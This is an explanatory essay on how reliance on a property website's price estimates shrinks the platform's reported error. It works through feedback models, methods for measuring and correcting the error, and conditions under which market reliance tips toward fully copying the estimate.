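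In a version of the earnings test, Shimao doubled the stated typical error of the private estimate. GPT-5.2 then lowered its weight on that estimate by 0.20, and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.31. If the models started from their weights in Shimao's main experiment, precision weighting would have lowered those weights by about 0.32 and 0.33, so GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly the full adjustment. Both models accepted the stated error of an estimate that nobody had made, although nothing in the task gave them a reason to doubt it.

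These results show that language models can do the arithmetic when the precision of each signal is known. An agent advising a homeowner would first have to judge the precision of its own information, and the models were poor at a related task. In Shimao's tests with company data, the models' 95 percent ranges contained the outcome only 45 to 60 percent of the time. An agent that overestimates its own precision will give a public estimate too little weight. Shimao also did not test whether a model would detect that a platform's reported error depends on prices the platform had influenced. An agent that weighted signals perfectly but accepted the reported error would behave like the homeowner in the theory, without the human tendency to underweight the platform's estimate.

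### Two mistakes in opposite directions

Underweighting the estimate lowers reliance at any reported error, while taking the reported error at face value raises reliance whenever that error is too small. To combine these effects, suppose the homeowner counts only a fraction k of the precision the website reports. Her reliance is then k/(k + ŝ), where ŝ is the reported error variance divided by her own error variance. The table assumes her typical error is $10,000. A k of 0.83 matches the participants in the online urn experiment and 0.3 roughly matches the radiologists, though neither group was valuing houses.

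| Typical error the website reports | Reliance with no underweighting | Reliance if k = 0.83 | Reliance if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| $15,000 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| $10,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| $5,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

If the website's true typical error is $20,000, the best reliance is 0.2 in every row. A homeowner with a k of 0.3 relies on the website far too little when it reports its error correctly. When it reports $11,000, she relies on it about the right amount, because her underweighting offsets the understated error. She would be worse off than without the website only if it reported an error below about $6,700, compared with $12,200 for someone who gives the reported precision full weight. But underweighting doesn't prevent overreliance if the reported error keeps falling, because reliance approaches 1 as the reported error approaches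 zero, for any k above zero.

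## Why a platform's reported error falls when people use its estimate

People who give a website's estimate some weight move sale prices toward it, and the company then measures the estimate's accuracy against those prices. The homeowner's house has a true value of $1,000,000 and an estimate of $970,000, so the estimate is $30,000 too low regardless of how much weight people give it. If nobody looks at the estimate, the house sells for $1,000,000 on average and the company records an error of $30,000. If everyone gives the estimate a weight of 0.2, the average price is $994,000 and the recorded error is $24,000. With a weight of 0.5, the average price is $985,000 and the recorded error is $15,000.

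### From sale prices to the reported error

Malik and Manzoor turn this into a formula for all the houses a platform values. Each person values a house at αz + (1 − α)x. When many people's valuations are averaged, their private errors cancel, leaving αz + (1 − α)v.

Actual prices scatter around that average, because it matters which buyer and seller happen to meet and how wrong their opinions were. Without the website, the variance of this scatter is δσ_e². The outcome noise share (δ) is the fraction of private error variance that survives into sale prices after buyers and sellers have learned from one another. With the website, people disagree less, because their valuations now differ only in the part (1 − α)x. That multiplies the typical disagreement by 1 − α and its variance by (1 − α)². The sale price is therefore

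p = (1 − α)v + αz + noise, where the noise has variance (1 − α)²δσ_e²

Subtracting the price from the estimate gives the error that the company records:

z − p = (1 − α)(z − v) − noise

The last step is to square this and average over many houses. The product of the two terms drops out, because luck in a sale is unrelated to the mistake the algorithm had already made about the house. The reported error is

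σ̂_z² = (1 − α)²(σ_z² + δσ_e²)

Malik and Manzoor's main text misprints σ_e² as σ_z² in the noise term, but their appendix has the formula right.

The reported typical error is thus 1 − α times what it would be if nobody used the estimate. A reliance of 0.2 lowers it by a fifth, and a reliance of 0.5 halves it. In the table, variances are in units of the private error, and the dollar figures assume a typical private error of $10,000. With δ at 1/6 and a true error of 3.83, the reported error is 4 when nobody uses the estimate. The true error is the same throughout because the algorithm doesn't change.

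| Reliance | Reported error | True error | Reported typical error | True typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.83 | $20,000 | $19,600 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 3.83 | $16,000 | $19,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.83 | $10,000 | $19,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.83 | $4,000 | $19,600 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.83 | $0 | $19,600 |

Malik and Manzoor put δ at 1/6 in the simplest version of their market. In that version a third of houses sell for a fixed amount less than the rest, but the variance of those prices seems to give δ = 1/12 instead. The choice hardly matters here, since with 1/12 the true error in the table would be 3.92.

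A more important assumption is that prices vary only because people disagree about value. A seller who has to move by Friday may accept a low offer even if everyone agrees what the house is worth, and greater reliance on the estimate would not reduce that kind of noise. If there are such sales, the reported error never falls to zero.

### When the reported error becomes too small

When nobody uses the estimate, the noise in sale prices makes the platform overstate its error, and Malik and Manzoor see no cause for alarm in that. The reported error falls below the true error once

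(1 − α)² < σ_z² / (σ_z² + δσ_e²)

In the example, the platform starts to understate its error at a reliance of about 0.02, when people give its estimate 2 percent of the weight. The threshold is higher for very accurate estimates. It would be 0.39 if the true error were a tenth of the private error.

The reported error still correctly measures how close the sale price will be to the estimate. If reliance is 0.5 and errors are normal, a range of $19,600 on either side of the estimate contains the sale price 95 percent of the time, but it contains the true value only 68 percent of the time. A homeowner can therefore use the reported error to predict what her house will sell for next month, but not to decide how much weight the estimate deserves against her own information, because that depends on the estimate's distance from the true value. Once the market's reliance passes about 0.4, the reported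 typical error drops below $12,000, which is low enough that taking it at face value is worse than ignoring the estimate.

The understatement also gives popular platforms an advantage over better ones. Suppose the market gives the website in the table a weight of 0.3, so that it reports a typical error of $14,000. A new company has a better algorithm, with a true typical error of $15,000, but nobody uses it yet. If the two algorithms' mistakes are unrelated, the new company will report about $16,400. It looks less accurate than the website partly because the prices it is tested against contain three tenths of the website's errors.

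### Why a held-out test set does not help

Engineers usually test an algorithm on held-out data, meaning cases they did not use to train it, so it can't score well by memorizing the answers. Property platforms do the same with recent sales.

But the company withholds these sales only from the algorithm. The buyers and sellers had seen the estimate before they agreed on a price. A held-out test keeps a house's sale price from influencing its estimate, but it does not stop the estimate from influencing the price. Testing on more sales only measures the same reduced error more precisely.

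The company also wouldn't notice this effect by checking whether its estimates are too high or too low on average. When people rely on the estimates, prices move toward them in both cases, so the average gap between estimate and price stays at zero while the typical size of the gap shrinks.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Some predictions change outcomes in ways that make the predictions less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, describes American school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low chance. When the help works, students who the system predicted would drop out graduate instead, so predictions that were useful count as errors in its record.

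*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) considers a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

Replacing the score repeatedly can make its predictions swing up and down. Suppose a group of patients has a 40 percent risk of admission if doctors do nothing, and doctors reduce that risk by half a percentage point for every point the score predicts. The first score is 40 percent, and 20 percent of the patients are admitted. The second score is 20 percent, so doctors do less and admissions rise to 30 percent. The next scores are 30 and 25 percent, and they eventually settle near 27 percent. Liley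 and colleagues prove that if doctors respond strongly enough, the scores end up alternating between two values instead. They consider both settling and alternating undesirable. Even a score that settles describes the risk after treatment, so someone who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk.

A model can also become more accurate when its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have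 helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model then distinguishes patients who live longer from those who die sooner better than it did before.

Better accuracy after a model comes into use can therefore be a sign of harm. Accuracy can fall because a model helps patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw it. They also examine calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. In their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients, because doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where the change had no effect. Similarly, if a house-price algorithm and the market stay the same, the reported error can remain unchanged after launch only if nobody uses the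 estimate.

Hospitals and property platforms need different remedies because hospitals can observe the outcome they care about, which is how patients do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This comparison doesn't require measuring the model's accuracy. A property platform never observes true values, so it can't compare how close two groups of prices are to them and has to correct the accuracy figure itself.

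### Recovering the true error

A platform that knows how much people rely on its estimate can solve the formula for the true error:

σ_z² = σ̂_z²/(1 − α)² − δσ_e²

At a reliance of 0.5, the reported error is 1, and the correction gives the correct value, 1/0.25 − 0.17 = 3.83. The platform may not know δ or the private error, but it can leave out the last term and get a typical error of $20,000 instead of $19,600.

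It does need to know α, which can't be determined from sale records alone, because prices that closely match the estimates could mean either that people follow the website or that the algorithm is accurate. Asking people is also unreliable, since most participants in the urn experiment did not realize how they had weighted their information.

The company could avoid the problem if it kept publishing the error it measured before anyone saw its estimates, but that figure goes out of date as the market and the algorithm change. Liley and colleagues point out that when an old model's accuracy changes, it is hard to tell whether the world has changed or the model has influenced it.

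### Changing estimates at random

A platform can measure reliance by altering some of its estimates at random. If adding $2,000 to an estimate raises the sale price by $1,000 on average, reliance is 0.5.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). Their example is an algorithm that identifies news pages partly by how often people click on them. If the search engine displays those pages more prominently, they get more clicks, and the algorithm then rates them as more likely to be news. To detect such loops, they add a small random number to each prediction and check whether later predictions move with it. The random number is unrelated to anything else, so later predictions can follow it only if the published prediction affected them.

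The platform can measure α more accurately when the random changes are larger relative to the ordinary variation in outcomes. For house prices, the uncertainty in α is roughly the typical gap between price and unaltered estimate, divided by the typical random change and by the square root of the number of sales. At a reliance of 0.5, the typical gap is $10,000, so random changes of about $2,000 over 10,000 sales would give α to within about 0.05.

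Comparing each price with the unaltered estimate for the same house reduces the number of sales the platform needs. If it used raw prices instead, and these typically varied by $300,000 from house to house, it would need nine million sales for the same accuracy. Wager and colleagues make the general point that removing the variation a platform can already predict makes feedback easier to measure.

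*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes a tradeoff in the method, since more noise measures feedback better but makes the published predictions worse. In the housing example, changes of $2,000 raise the estimate's true typical error by only about $100, but a homeowner whose estimate happens to fall by $2,000 can expect to sell for $1,000 less. Malik and Manzoor note that websites run such experiments all the time, but they think the public scrutiny of housing may rule them out. For their own measurement, they used accidental errors, which they found by comparing estimates for the same house and date before and after Zillow updated its algorithm.

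The experiment can also underestimate reliance, because some buyers and sellers will have seen the estimate before the platform altered it and will not respond to the change. If measured reliance is 0.4 but true reliance is 0.5, the corrected typical error is $16,200, which is still too low.

Small changes to an estimate also show only how people respond to small changes. People may follow an estimate that moves by $2,000 but ignore one that is obviously wrong by $200,000. Wager and colleagues fit a curve so that the response can vary with the prediction, but they assume that the effect depends only on the published number. They tested the method by adding artificial feedback to a search engine's records. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback even though the feedback broke this assumption. This was a demanding test of the statistics, but it did not involve people reacting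 to real predictions.

A weak influence is hard to detect in any experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for influence on yes-or-no outcomes by assigning predictions at random before a model is used. By their formula, detecting that a prediction raises the chance of an outcome from 50 to 60 percent takes about 190 cases in each group, while detecting a rise from 50 to 51 percent takes about 19,200. This is not a serious limitation for property estimates, because a reliance too small to detect has little effect on the reported error. At a reliance of 0.02, the reported typical error is only 2 percent lower than if nobody used the estimate.

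### Hiding the estimate

The platform can also hide its estimates for a random sample of houses and measure its accuracy only on those, by comparing each hidden estimate with the sale price. Reliance is then zero because buyers and sellers have not seen the estimates. The platform reports a typical error of $20,000, slightly more than the true figure, and does not have to measure α. Malik and Manzoor suggest that it could also use these sales to calculate its estimates.

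Hiding estimates requires far fewer sales than altering them. If errors are normally distributed, 50 sales of houses with hidden estimates measure the typical error to within about 10 percent. The experiment with 10,000 altered estimates is no more precise, because an uncertainty of 0.05 in α is 10 percent of 1 − α when α is 0.5. But most houses do not sell in a given year. If one in twenty does, the platform would have to hide 1,000 estimates for a year to get 50 sales, and it would need a separate sample for each city where it wanted to publish its accuracy.

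Hidden estimates leak as well. Malik and Manzoor expect owners to look up similar houses nearby, and they doubt people would see a missing estimate as random. Zillow already withholds estimates it considers too uncertain, so a buyer might take a blank as a sign that something is odd about the house. Still, hiding some estimates is much better than hiding none, even with this leakage. If people indirectly give the hidden estimates a weight of 0.1, the platform measures a typical error of $18,000, compared with the $10,000 it would report from ordinary sales at a reliance of 0.5. Hiding estimates for whole neighborhoods would reduce the leak, but neighboring houses tend to share the same errors, so the platform would need to hide more estimates.

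Liley and colleagues propose a similar hold-out group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score, and acknowledge the ethical problem that these patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. A larger group makes the next score more accurate but deprives more patients of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) analyze this tradeoff in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* and prove that the total loss can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the population. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total loss, or half as much per patient.

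Homeowners who give the estimate more than twice the best weight would do better not to see it. Hiding the estimate therefore harms people least when they rely on it too much, which is also when the platform most needs the correction.

### Why the correction fails near full reliance

The correction divides the reported error by (1 − α)², which magnifies any mistake as α approaches 1. The table shows the typical error a platform would calculate if it measured reliance slightly wrong, or if prices also contained $3,000 of noise that does not shrink as reliance grows, such as noise from sellers in a hurry. The correct typical error is $19,600 in every row.

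| Actual reliance | Measured 0.02 too low | Measured 0.02 too high | Measured correctly, with $3,000 of extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $19,100 | $20,100 | $19,900 |
| 0.5 | $18,800 | $20,400 | $20,500 |
| 0.8 | $17,700 | $21,800 | $24,700 |
| 0.9 | $16,200 | $24,700 | $35,800 |

In an experiment with random changes, a limited number of sales would not by itself cause this problem. Prices stay closer to the estimate as reliance rises, so α becomes easier to measure at the same rate as the correction becomes more sensitive to errors in it. Leaks and leftover noise do not shrink as reliance rises.

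Differences in reliance between houses cause another error. Suppose reliance is 0.1 for half of the houses and 0.5 for the rest. A platform that corrects its overall error using the average reliance of 0.3 will calculate a typical error of $20,400, when the correct figure is $19,600. It should correct each group separately.

At a reliance of 1, every house sells for its estimate, so the reported error is zero and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. The platform cannot learn the true error from ordinary sale records, however many it has. It could still learn it from houses whose estimates are hidden, provided their buyers and sellers have information of their own.

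### Whether a platform would want to correct it

A platform that corrects its reported error for people's reliance on its estimate will look worse, even though its algorithm hasn't changed. At a reliance of 0.5, it would have to report a typical error of $19,600 instead of $10,000, while a competitor with an equally good algorithm and equally trusting users could keep reporting $10,000.

Malik and Manzoor argue that the way property platforms make money weakens the motive further. The platforms earn much of their income by selling advertising to estate agents and other local services. A low reported error probably makes the estimate seem more informative and attracts visitors, and hiding estimates would give people less reason to visit.

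Malik and Manzoor expect uncorrected feedback to benefit a platform that also buys, renovates and resells houses. Such a platform can spread random gains and losses over hundreds of houses, is good at pricing them, and wants to sell quickly. It also needs to predict what a house will sell for within a few months, and the uncorrected error accurately measures how well it does this. This part of the argument applies only to platforms that trade in houses.

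Companies also have reasons to correct the error, including the risk to their reputation, the threat of regulation and ethics. Malik and Manzoor mention these reasons but do not model the platform's decision, so their argument identifies plausible incentives but does not show that any company has chosen to leave its error uncorrected. They expect that regulators may eventually have to control such algorithms. A regulator could check an ordinary accuracy figure against public sale records. To check a corrected figure, it would need the platform to hide or alter estimates, or it would have to wait for accidental errors like those Malik and Manzoor used.

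## When reliance and reported accuracy reinforce each other

When the platform reports a smaller error, people rely more on its estimates, and that greater reliance lowers the next reported error. Whether reliance settles at a moderate level or keeps rising to its maximum depends on one number, which the platform could calculate before showing anyone its estimates.

Call each pass through the loop, from one published error to the next, a round. The platform keeps the same algorithm throughout, and the true error stays constant. (In practice platforms retrain their algorithms on recent prices, which can change the true error too.)

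The number that matters is the starting error ratio (A), which is the reported error before anyone uses the estimate, divided by the private error. If the platform's tests before launch show a typical error of $20,000, and people judging their own houses are typically off by $10,000, A is 4. At a reliance of α the reported error is A(1 − α)² times the private error, so the precision weight for the next round is

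F(α) = 1 / (1 + A(1 − α)²)

The true error and the luck in individual sales affect the path of reliance only through A.

### Where reliance can come to rest

At a fixed point, F(α) equals α. Multiplying out gives

(1 − α)[Aα(1 − α) − 1] = 0

One solution is α = 1, because the reported error is zero at full reliance, and an error of zero justifies copying the estimate. This holds for any value of A. Even a website that drew its figures at random would have a reported error of zero if everyone copied them.

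Any other fixed point must satisfy α(1 − α) = 1/A. The left side is at most one quarter, when α is one half, so there are solutions only if A is at least 4. This means reliance can settle below 1 only if the platform's typical error before launch is at least twice people's own. Malik and Manzoor prove this threshold, apart from a very small correction for retraining. They also prove that the platform understates its error at every fixed point.

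They do not ask which fixed points are stable. The following analysis of stability and tipping, including the numbers, is an extension of their model.

### Three launches

The table follows reliance from zero for three algorithms. People's own typical error is $10,000 in each case.

| Round | $25,000 before launch (A = 6.25) | $20,000 before launch (A = 4) | $17,300 before launch (A = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
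| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

With the least accurate algorithm, reliance settles at 0.2 within a few rounds. The platform then reports a typical error of $20,000, the same figure the homeowner saw when she first chose a reliance of 0.2. So the website she used may already have been at a fixed point, with a true typical error of $24,700 that nobody could observe.

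With the most accurate of the three, no fixed point stops reliance from rising to 1. The homeowner ends up repeating the website's figure, so the website reports no error, even though its true typical error is still $16,800.

The middle column is Malik and Manzoor's example. They put the reported error at 4 and the true error at 3.5, in units of the private error, which implies that the outcome noise share (δ) is 0.5 instead of the 1/6 in their model of the market. This slip doesn't affect the path of reliance, because A is 4 in both cases. They describe reliance as coming to equilibrium at 0.5, and it does approach that level, but so slowly that it is still about 0.01 short after a hundred rounds.

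An algorithm just past the threshold is harder to recognize. If A is 3.9, which means a typical error of about $19,700 before launch, reliance takes fourteen rounds to rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but only ten to rise from 0.60 to 0.99. Someone watching during the slow period could easily conclude that the market had settled. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that their model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so the slow period could last a few months or many years.

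### Which fixed points are stable

The slope of F at a fixed point measures how much of a small disturbance carries into the next round, so it can be used to test whether the point is stable. According to Math Insight's *The stability of equilibria for discrete dynamical systems*, a page of course material, a fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range. If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, the test is inconclusive.

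Differentiating F gives

F′(α) = 2A(1 − α) / [1 + A(1 − α)²]² = 2A(1 − α)F(α)²

At a fixed point below 1, F(α) is α and A(1 − α) is 1/α, so the slope of F there is 2α for any A. Fixed points below one half are therefore stable, and those between one half and 1 are unstable.

When A is 6.25, the fixed points are 0.2 and 0.8. The slope at 0.2 is 0.4, so if a news story pushes reliance up by 0.01, the increase shrinks to about 0.004 a round later. At 0.8 the slope is 1.6, and the same increase grows to about 0.016. The upper fixed point is therefore a threshold, and reliance that starts at 0.79 falls to 0.2, while reliance that starts at 0.81 rises to 1.

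The slope at full reliance is 0 because of the factor 1 − α. Full reliance is therefore stable for every algorithm, good or bad, and reliance that is already close to full approaches it quickly. When A is 3, for example, a reliance of 0.94 rises to 0.99 in one round and to 0.9997 in the next.

When A is exactly 4, the two lower fixed points merge at 0.5, where the slope is 1. Reliance below 0.5 rises toward that point, so the loop stops short of collapse, as Malik and Manzoor say. But any push past 0.5 would start reliance climbing to 1.

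F never slopes downward, so reliance keeps moving in one direction and doesn't overshoot. The hospital risk scores, by contrast, could alternate between two values.

"Stable" has a weaker meaning in the study of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that change what they predict, than it does here. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performatively stable models as the fixed points of repeated retraining, and by an equivalent definition the watershed at 0.8 would be stable. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) find in simulations that disturbances to Zillow's estimates and prices die out, mainly because every effect in the chain is smaller than one. Their reasoning resembles the slope test, but their result is about errors in prices, not reliance.

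### How a better algorithm tips the market

Suppose reliance has settled at 0.2 with the $25,000 algorithm, and the company then replaces it with a more accurate one, whose typical error would have been $17,300 before launch. The reported typical error immediately drops from $20,000 to $13,900. Over the following rounds, reliance rises to 0.34, 0.44, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.83, and then on to 1.

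Suppose the company then brings back the old algorithm. If it does so within six rounds, reliance is still below the 0.8 threshold and falls back to 0.2. If it does so in the seventh round or later, reliance has passed the threshold and rises to 1 even under the old algorithm. The same algorithm in the same market can therefore lead to a reliance of 0.2 or 1, depending on how long the company used the new one.

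A much worse algorithm wouldn't necessarily lower reliance either, because reliance falls only if A is greater than 1/[α(1 − α)]. At a reliance of 0.95, the algorithm's pre-launch typical error would have to be above $45,900, and at 0.99 it would have to be above $100,000. At exactly 1, no algorithm would lower reliance, because prices match whatever the website displays.

Tipping can also start when people's own judgment gets worse, which lowers A even though the algorithm has not changed. For the $25,000 algorithm, the low fixed point disappears once people's typical error rises from $10,000 to about $12,600. A decline of that size is plausible, because owners who can look up a figure whenever they like may stop asking neighbors what their houses sold for. Malik and Manzoor do not model this decline, but they note that the loop is stronger under the conditions that should make an algorithm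 most useful, such as plentiful data and people who are poor at pricing houses.

Malik and Manzoor don't think full reliance would last forever. A group of houses may become so overpriced that sellers can't find buyers at the website's figure. People then lose trust, and reliance drops to zero. Their simulations show cycles in which the platform's overconfidence builds up and then disappears, and these cycles are milder where fewer people use the estimate. Such a collapse would bring reliance down, which restoring the old algorithm could not do. Reliance would then climb back only to 0.2 with the $25,000 algorithm, but would start toward 1 again with the $17,300 algorithm. The formula for F doesn't include this collapse. Malik and Manzoor add it as a plausible consequence of prices that no longer match what buyers will pay, and they leave modeling it properly to others.

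### Better or worse off than without the estimate

A stable level of reliance isn't necessarily a good one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, warns that retraining a model until it settles may not achieve the model's purpose. In the housing example, the obvious comparison is with people who have never heard of the website, who are typically off by $10,000. In the next table, δ is 1/6 and each market starts from zero reliance.

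| Typical error before launch | True typical error | Reliance settles at | Typical error of people's valuations | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $24,700 | 0.20 | $9,400 | $9,300 |
| $21,200 | $20,800 | 0.33 | $9,600 | $9,000 |
| $20,400 | $20,000 | 0.40 | $10,000 | $8,900 |
| $20,000 | $19,600 | 0.50 | $11,000 | $8,900 |
| $17,300 | $16,800 | 1 | $16,800 | $8,600 |
| $10,800 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $7,100 |
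| $7,100 | $5,800 | 1 | $5,800 | $5,000 |

The worst algorithm in the table barely harms people's judgment, because its reported error is still large enough to keep them cautious. As the algorithm improves, people's valuations get worse, although they would steadily improve if people used the best weight. When A is about 4.17, the valuations are no better than those people would form without the estimate. Reliance is then 0.4, twice the best weight of 0.2. If the algorithm improves a little more, the low fixed point disappears and people take on all of the algorithm's error. They benefit again only when the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

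An algorithm therefore leaves people worse informed if its true typical error is between $10,000 and $20,000, or one to two times their own. This range includes algorithms that a company would be proud to launch, because they value every house in the country for free and nearly as accurately as a local owner would.

Markets that have already tipped do even worse. The $25,000 algorithm is harmless at a reliance of 0.2, but bringing it back after the market has passed the watershed typically leaves people's valuations off by $24,700.

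These figures are about what people believe. Malik and Manzoor separate this from the error in sale prices, which in units of the private error is

δ(1 − α)² + α²σ_z²/σ_e²

An estimate can do less to improve sale prices, because bargaining had already removed most of the private errors from them before the website existed. Without an estimate, sale prices in the example are typically $4,100 from the true value. With the $25,000 algorithm and a reliance of 0.2, they are typically $5,900 from it, even though the buyers and sellers are better informed than before. More generally, a low fixed point makes sale prices less accurate than they were without the estimate whenever δ is one half or less. At full reliance, the estimate improves sale prices only if the algorithm's own typical error is below $4,100. An estimate may therefore help a homeowner learn what her house is worth while making sale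 prices a poorer guide for everyone else, such as a bank valuing the house next door.

Sellers also care about how long a sale takes. In Malik and Manzoor's model, disagreement about value hurts sellers because they have to stay on the market while they find out what buyers will pay. Reliance reduces disagreement, so more reliance benefits a seller who cares only about the average result, provided that waiting hurts the seller enough. Such a seller does best with full reliance. The website's mistakes are as likely to raise the price as to lower it, and they cancel out on average.

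Few people sell enough houses for that to help them much. At full reliance the sale is quick, but the price includes whatever error the algorithm made about that house, which Malik and Manzoor compare to a lottery. They find that sellers who dislike risk are worse off than without the estimate if the algorithm's true error is above a certain threshold. The threshold is lower for sellers who dislike risk more or can wait more easily, and for some it is low enough that full reliance is both the only fixed point and worse than no estimate. The exact threshold should be treated with caution, because Malik and Manzoor describe the penalty for risk as proportional to the variance of a seller's payoff, but their formula uses the standard deviation. Using the variance changes the threshold, but it is still lower for sellers who dislike risk more.

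### When some people hold back

Full reliance requires everyone to give up their own information completely. Malik and Manzoor also give a formula for people who put only a fraction λ of the precision weight on the estimate, either because they distrust it or because some of them never look at it:

α = λ / (1 + A(1 − α)²)

When λ is below 1, reliance is only λ even if the platform reports an error of zero. Some private information therefore always gets into prices, so the reported error can't reach zero, and full reliance is no longer a fixed point.

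How much this helps depends on A. When A is 4, fixed points satisfy α[1 + 4(1 − α)²] = λ. As α increases from 0, the left side rises to 1 at a reliance of 0.5, falls to 0.926 at 0.83, then rises again. If λ is between 0.926 and 1, there are three fixed points, and the highest is still close to full reliance. If λ is below 0.926, only the lowest remains, at a reliance of less than one third. A market in which one person in ten ignores the website (λ = 0.9) would settle at a reliance of about 0.31 and could not get stuck near full reliance.

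When A is 3 there is never more than one fixed point, but a small change in λ can move it a long way. Reliance settles at 0.43 when λ is 0.85 and at 0.82 when λ is 0.90. A modest increase in the number of users could look like a collapse of independent judgment, though the change would reverse if those users left.

Partial trust also makes tipping reversible. When λ is 0.95, an algorithm with a pre-launch typical error below about $18,900 tips the market into high reliance, and reliance drops back only if the company lets that error rise above about $23,600. Between those two values, reliance depends on the market's history.

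Malik and Manzoor's λ is not the same as the underweighting in experiments, where people counted only a fraction k of the precision they were told about. Someone who underweights in this way still copies an estimate with a reported error of zero, so full reliance remains a stable fixed point. Underweighting replaces A with A/k, so the low fixed point survives until A drops below 4k. Instead of tipping at a pre-launch typical error of $20,000, the market would tip at about $18,200 with the k of 0.83 from the online urn experiment, and at about $11,000 with the radiologists' k of 0.3. People's reluctance to use others' information therefore keeps the market from tipping to full reliance when the algorithm is mediocre, but not when it is good. With a k of 0.3, it prevents tipping in nearly all of the range where full reliance would do harm.

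Noise that reliance can't remove acts more like λ. If sellers in a hurry add $3,000 of typical error to prices, and A is 3 before this noise, reliance stops at about 0.89, which is below full reliance but still more than three times the best weight.

### Would the tipping be sudden?

The analysis so far has assumed that people are identical, and models that do this tend to exaggerate sudden changes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) describes people who solve a task themselves, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it, and who are more inclined to skip the check when they see others skipping it. A simplified version with identical people can have two stable outcomes, one careful and one careless, with a jump between them.

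Biswas then simulated 400 people who differed in ability and in skill at checking. As the influence of other people increased, the share of choices in which people checked the AI's answer fell from 29 percent to almost nothing. The decline was smooth, with no tipping point, and it made no difference whether people started out trusting the AI or doubting it. Biswas attributes this to the differences between people, to chance in a finite population, and to changes over time in how much checking is worth. The population still became careless, but it would not have been stuck that way if the influence of other people had declined.

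The housing loop works through a published accuracy figure rather than imitation, and differences in how much people know don't smooth it in the same way. Suppose half of the people are typically off by $5,000 and the other half by $20,000. If we ignore luck in individual sales, the low fixed point still disappears suddenly, at a pre-launch typical error of about $17,800. Full reliance also remains stable, because even the better-informed half defers to an estimate that appears never to be wrong. It can stop being stable only if some people keep some weight on their own information regardless of the reported error.

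Differences between houses are more likely to hide the jump. Apartments in one large building are easier for an algorithm to price than old farmhouses, so each kind of property has its own A. If people respond to the accuracy reported for their kind of property, reliance jumps first for apartments, and average reliance in a city rises gradually as other kinds follow one by one. If the platform instead publishes a single accuracy figure for the whole country, high reliance on apartment estimates lowers the error that farmhouse owners see, and they may rely on estimates that deserve very little weight.

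### People who know the true error

The loop also depends on people taking the reported error at face value. Malik and Manzoor consider sellers who understand the feedback and can work out the true error. These sellers use the true error to calculate the best precision weight. If the true error is constant, this weight does not depend on what other people do, so reliance settles at that level in one round and no spiral can start. With the $17,300 algorithm, reliance settles at 0.26 instead of 1. The platform still reports a typical error of $12,800 when the true figure is $16,800, but this no longer misleads anyone.

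It is less clear how people would learn the true error. They could correct the reported figure themselves if they knew how much everyone else relied on the estimate, but that correction breaks down near full reliance. Private opinions could provide evidence besides prices, because people still have them at full reliance, even if they no longer act on them. If many owners wrote down a valuation before looking at the website, the variance of the gaps between their figures and the website's would be the sum of the variances of the private error and the true error. For the $17,300 algorithm, the typical gap would be $19,600, compared with only $10,000 if the website were as accurate as it reported. Someone would have to collect the answers, because an owner who sees only one gap can't tell whose mistake it is.

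Reliance can fall even if only some people know the true error. With the same algorithm, suppose these people use the best weight and the rest believe the reported error. Average reliance settles at about 0.90 if 10 percent of people know the true error, about 0.55 if 20 percent do, and about 0.44 if 30 percent do. The informed people keep prices closer to true values, which raises the reported error and leads the others to rely less on the estimate. Even with 30 percent informed, though, average reliance is still much higher than the best weight of 0.26.

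## How errors carry over when the algorithm is retrained on prices it influenced

So far the algorithm has stayed fixed, but real platforms retrain theirs on recent sales, and the prices in those sales already contain part of the old estimates' errors. Suppose the website's estimates for the homeowner's house and all similar houses nearby are $30,000 too low. If everyone gives the estimates a weight of 0.5, the houses sell for $15,000 too little on average, and an algorithm retrained on those sales produces estimates that are $15,000 too low. The next version's estimates are $7,500 too low, and the error soon becomes negligible. With a weight of 0.9, the error shrinks by only a tenth with each retraining and is still about $16,000 after six.

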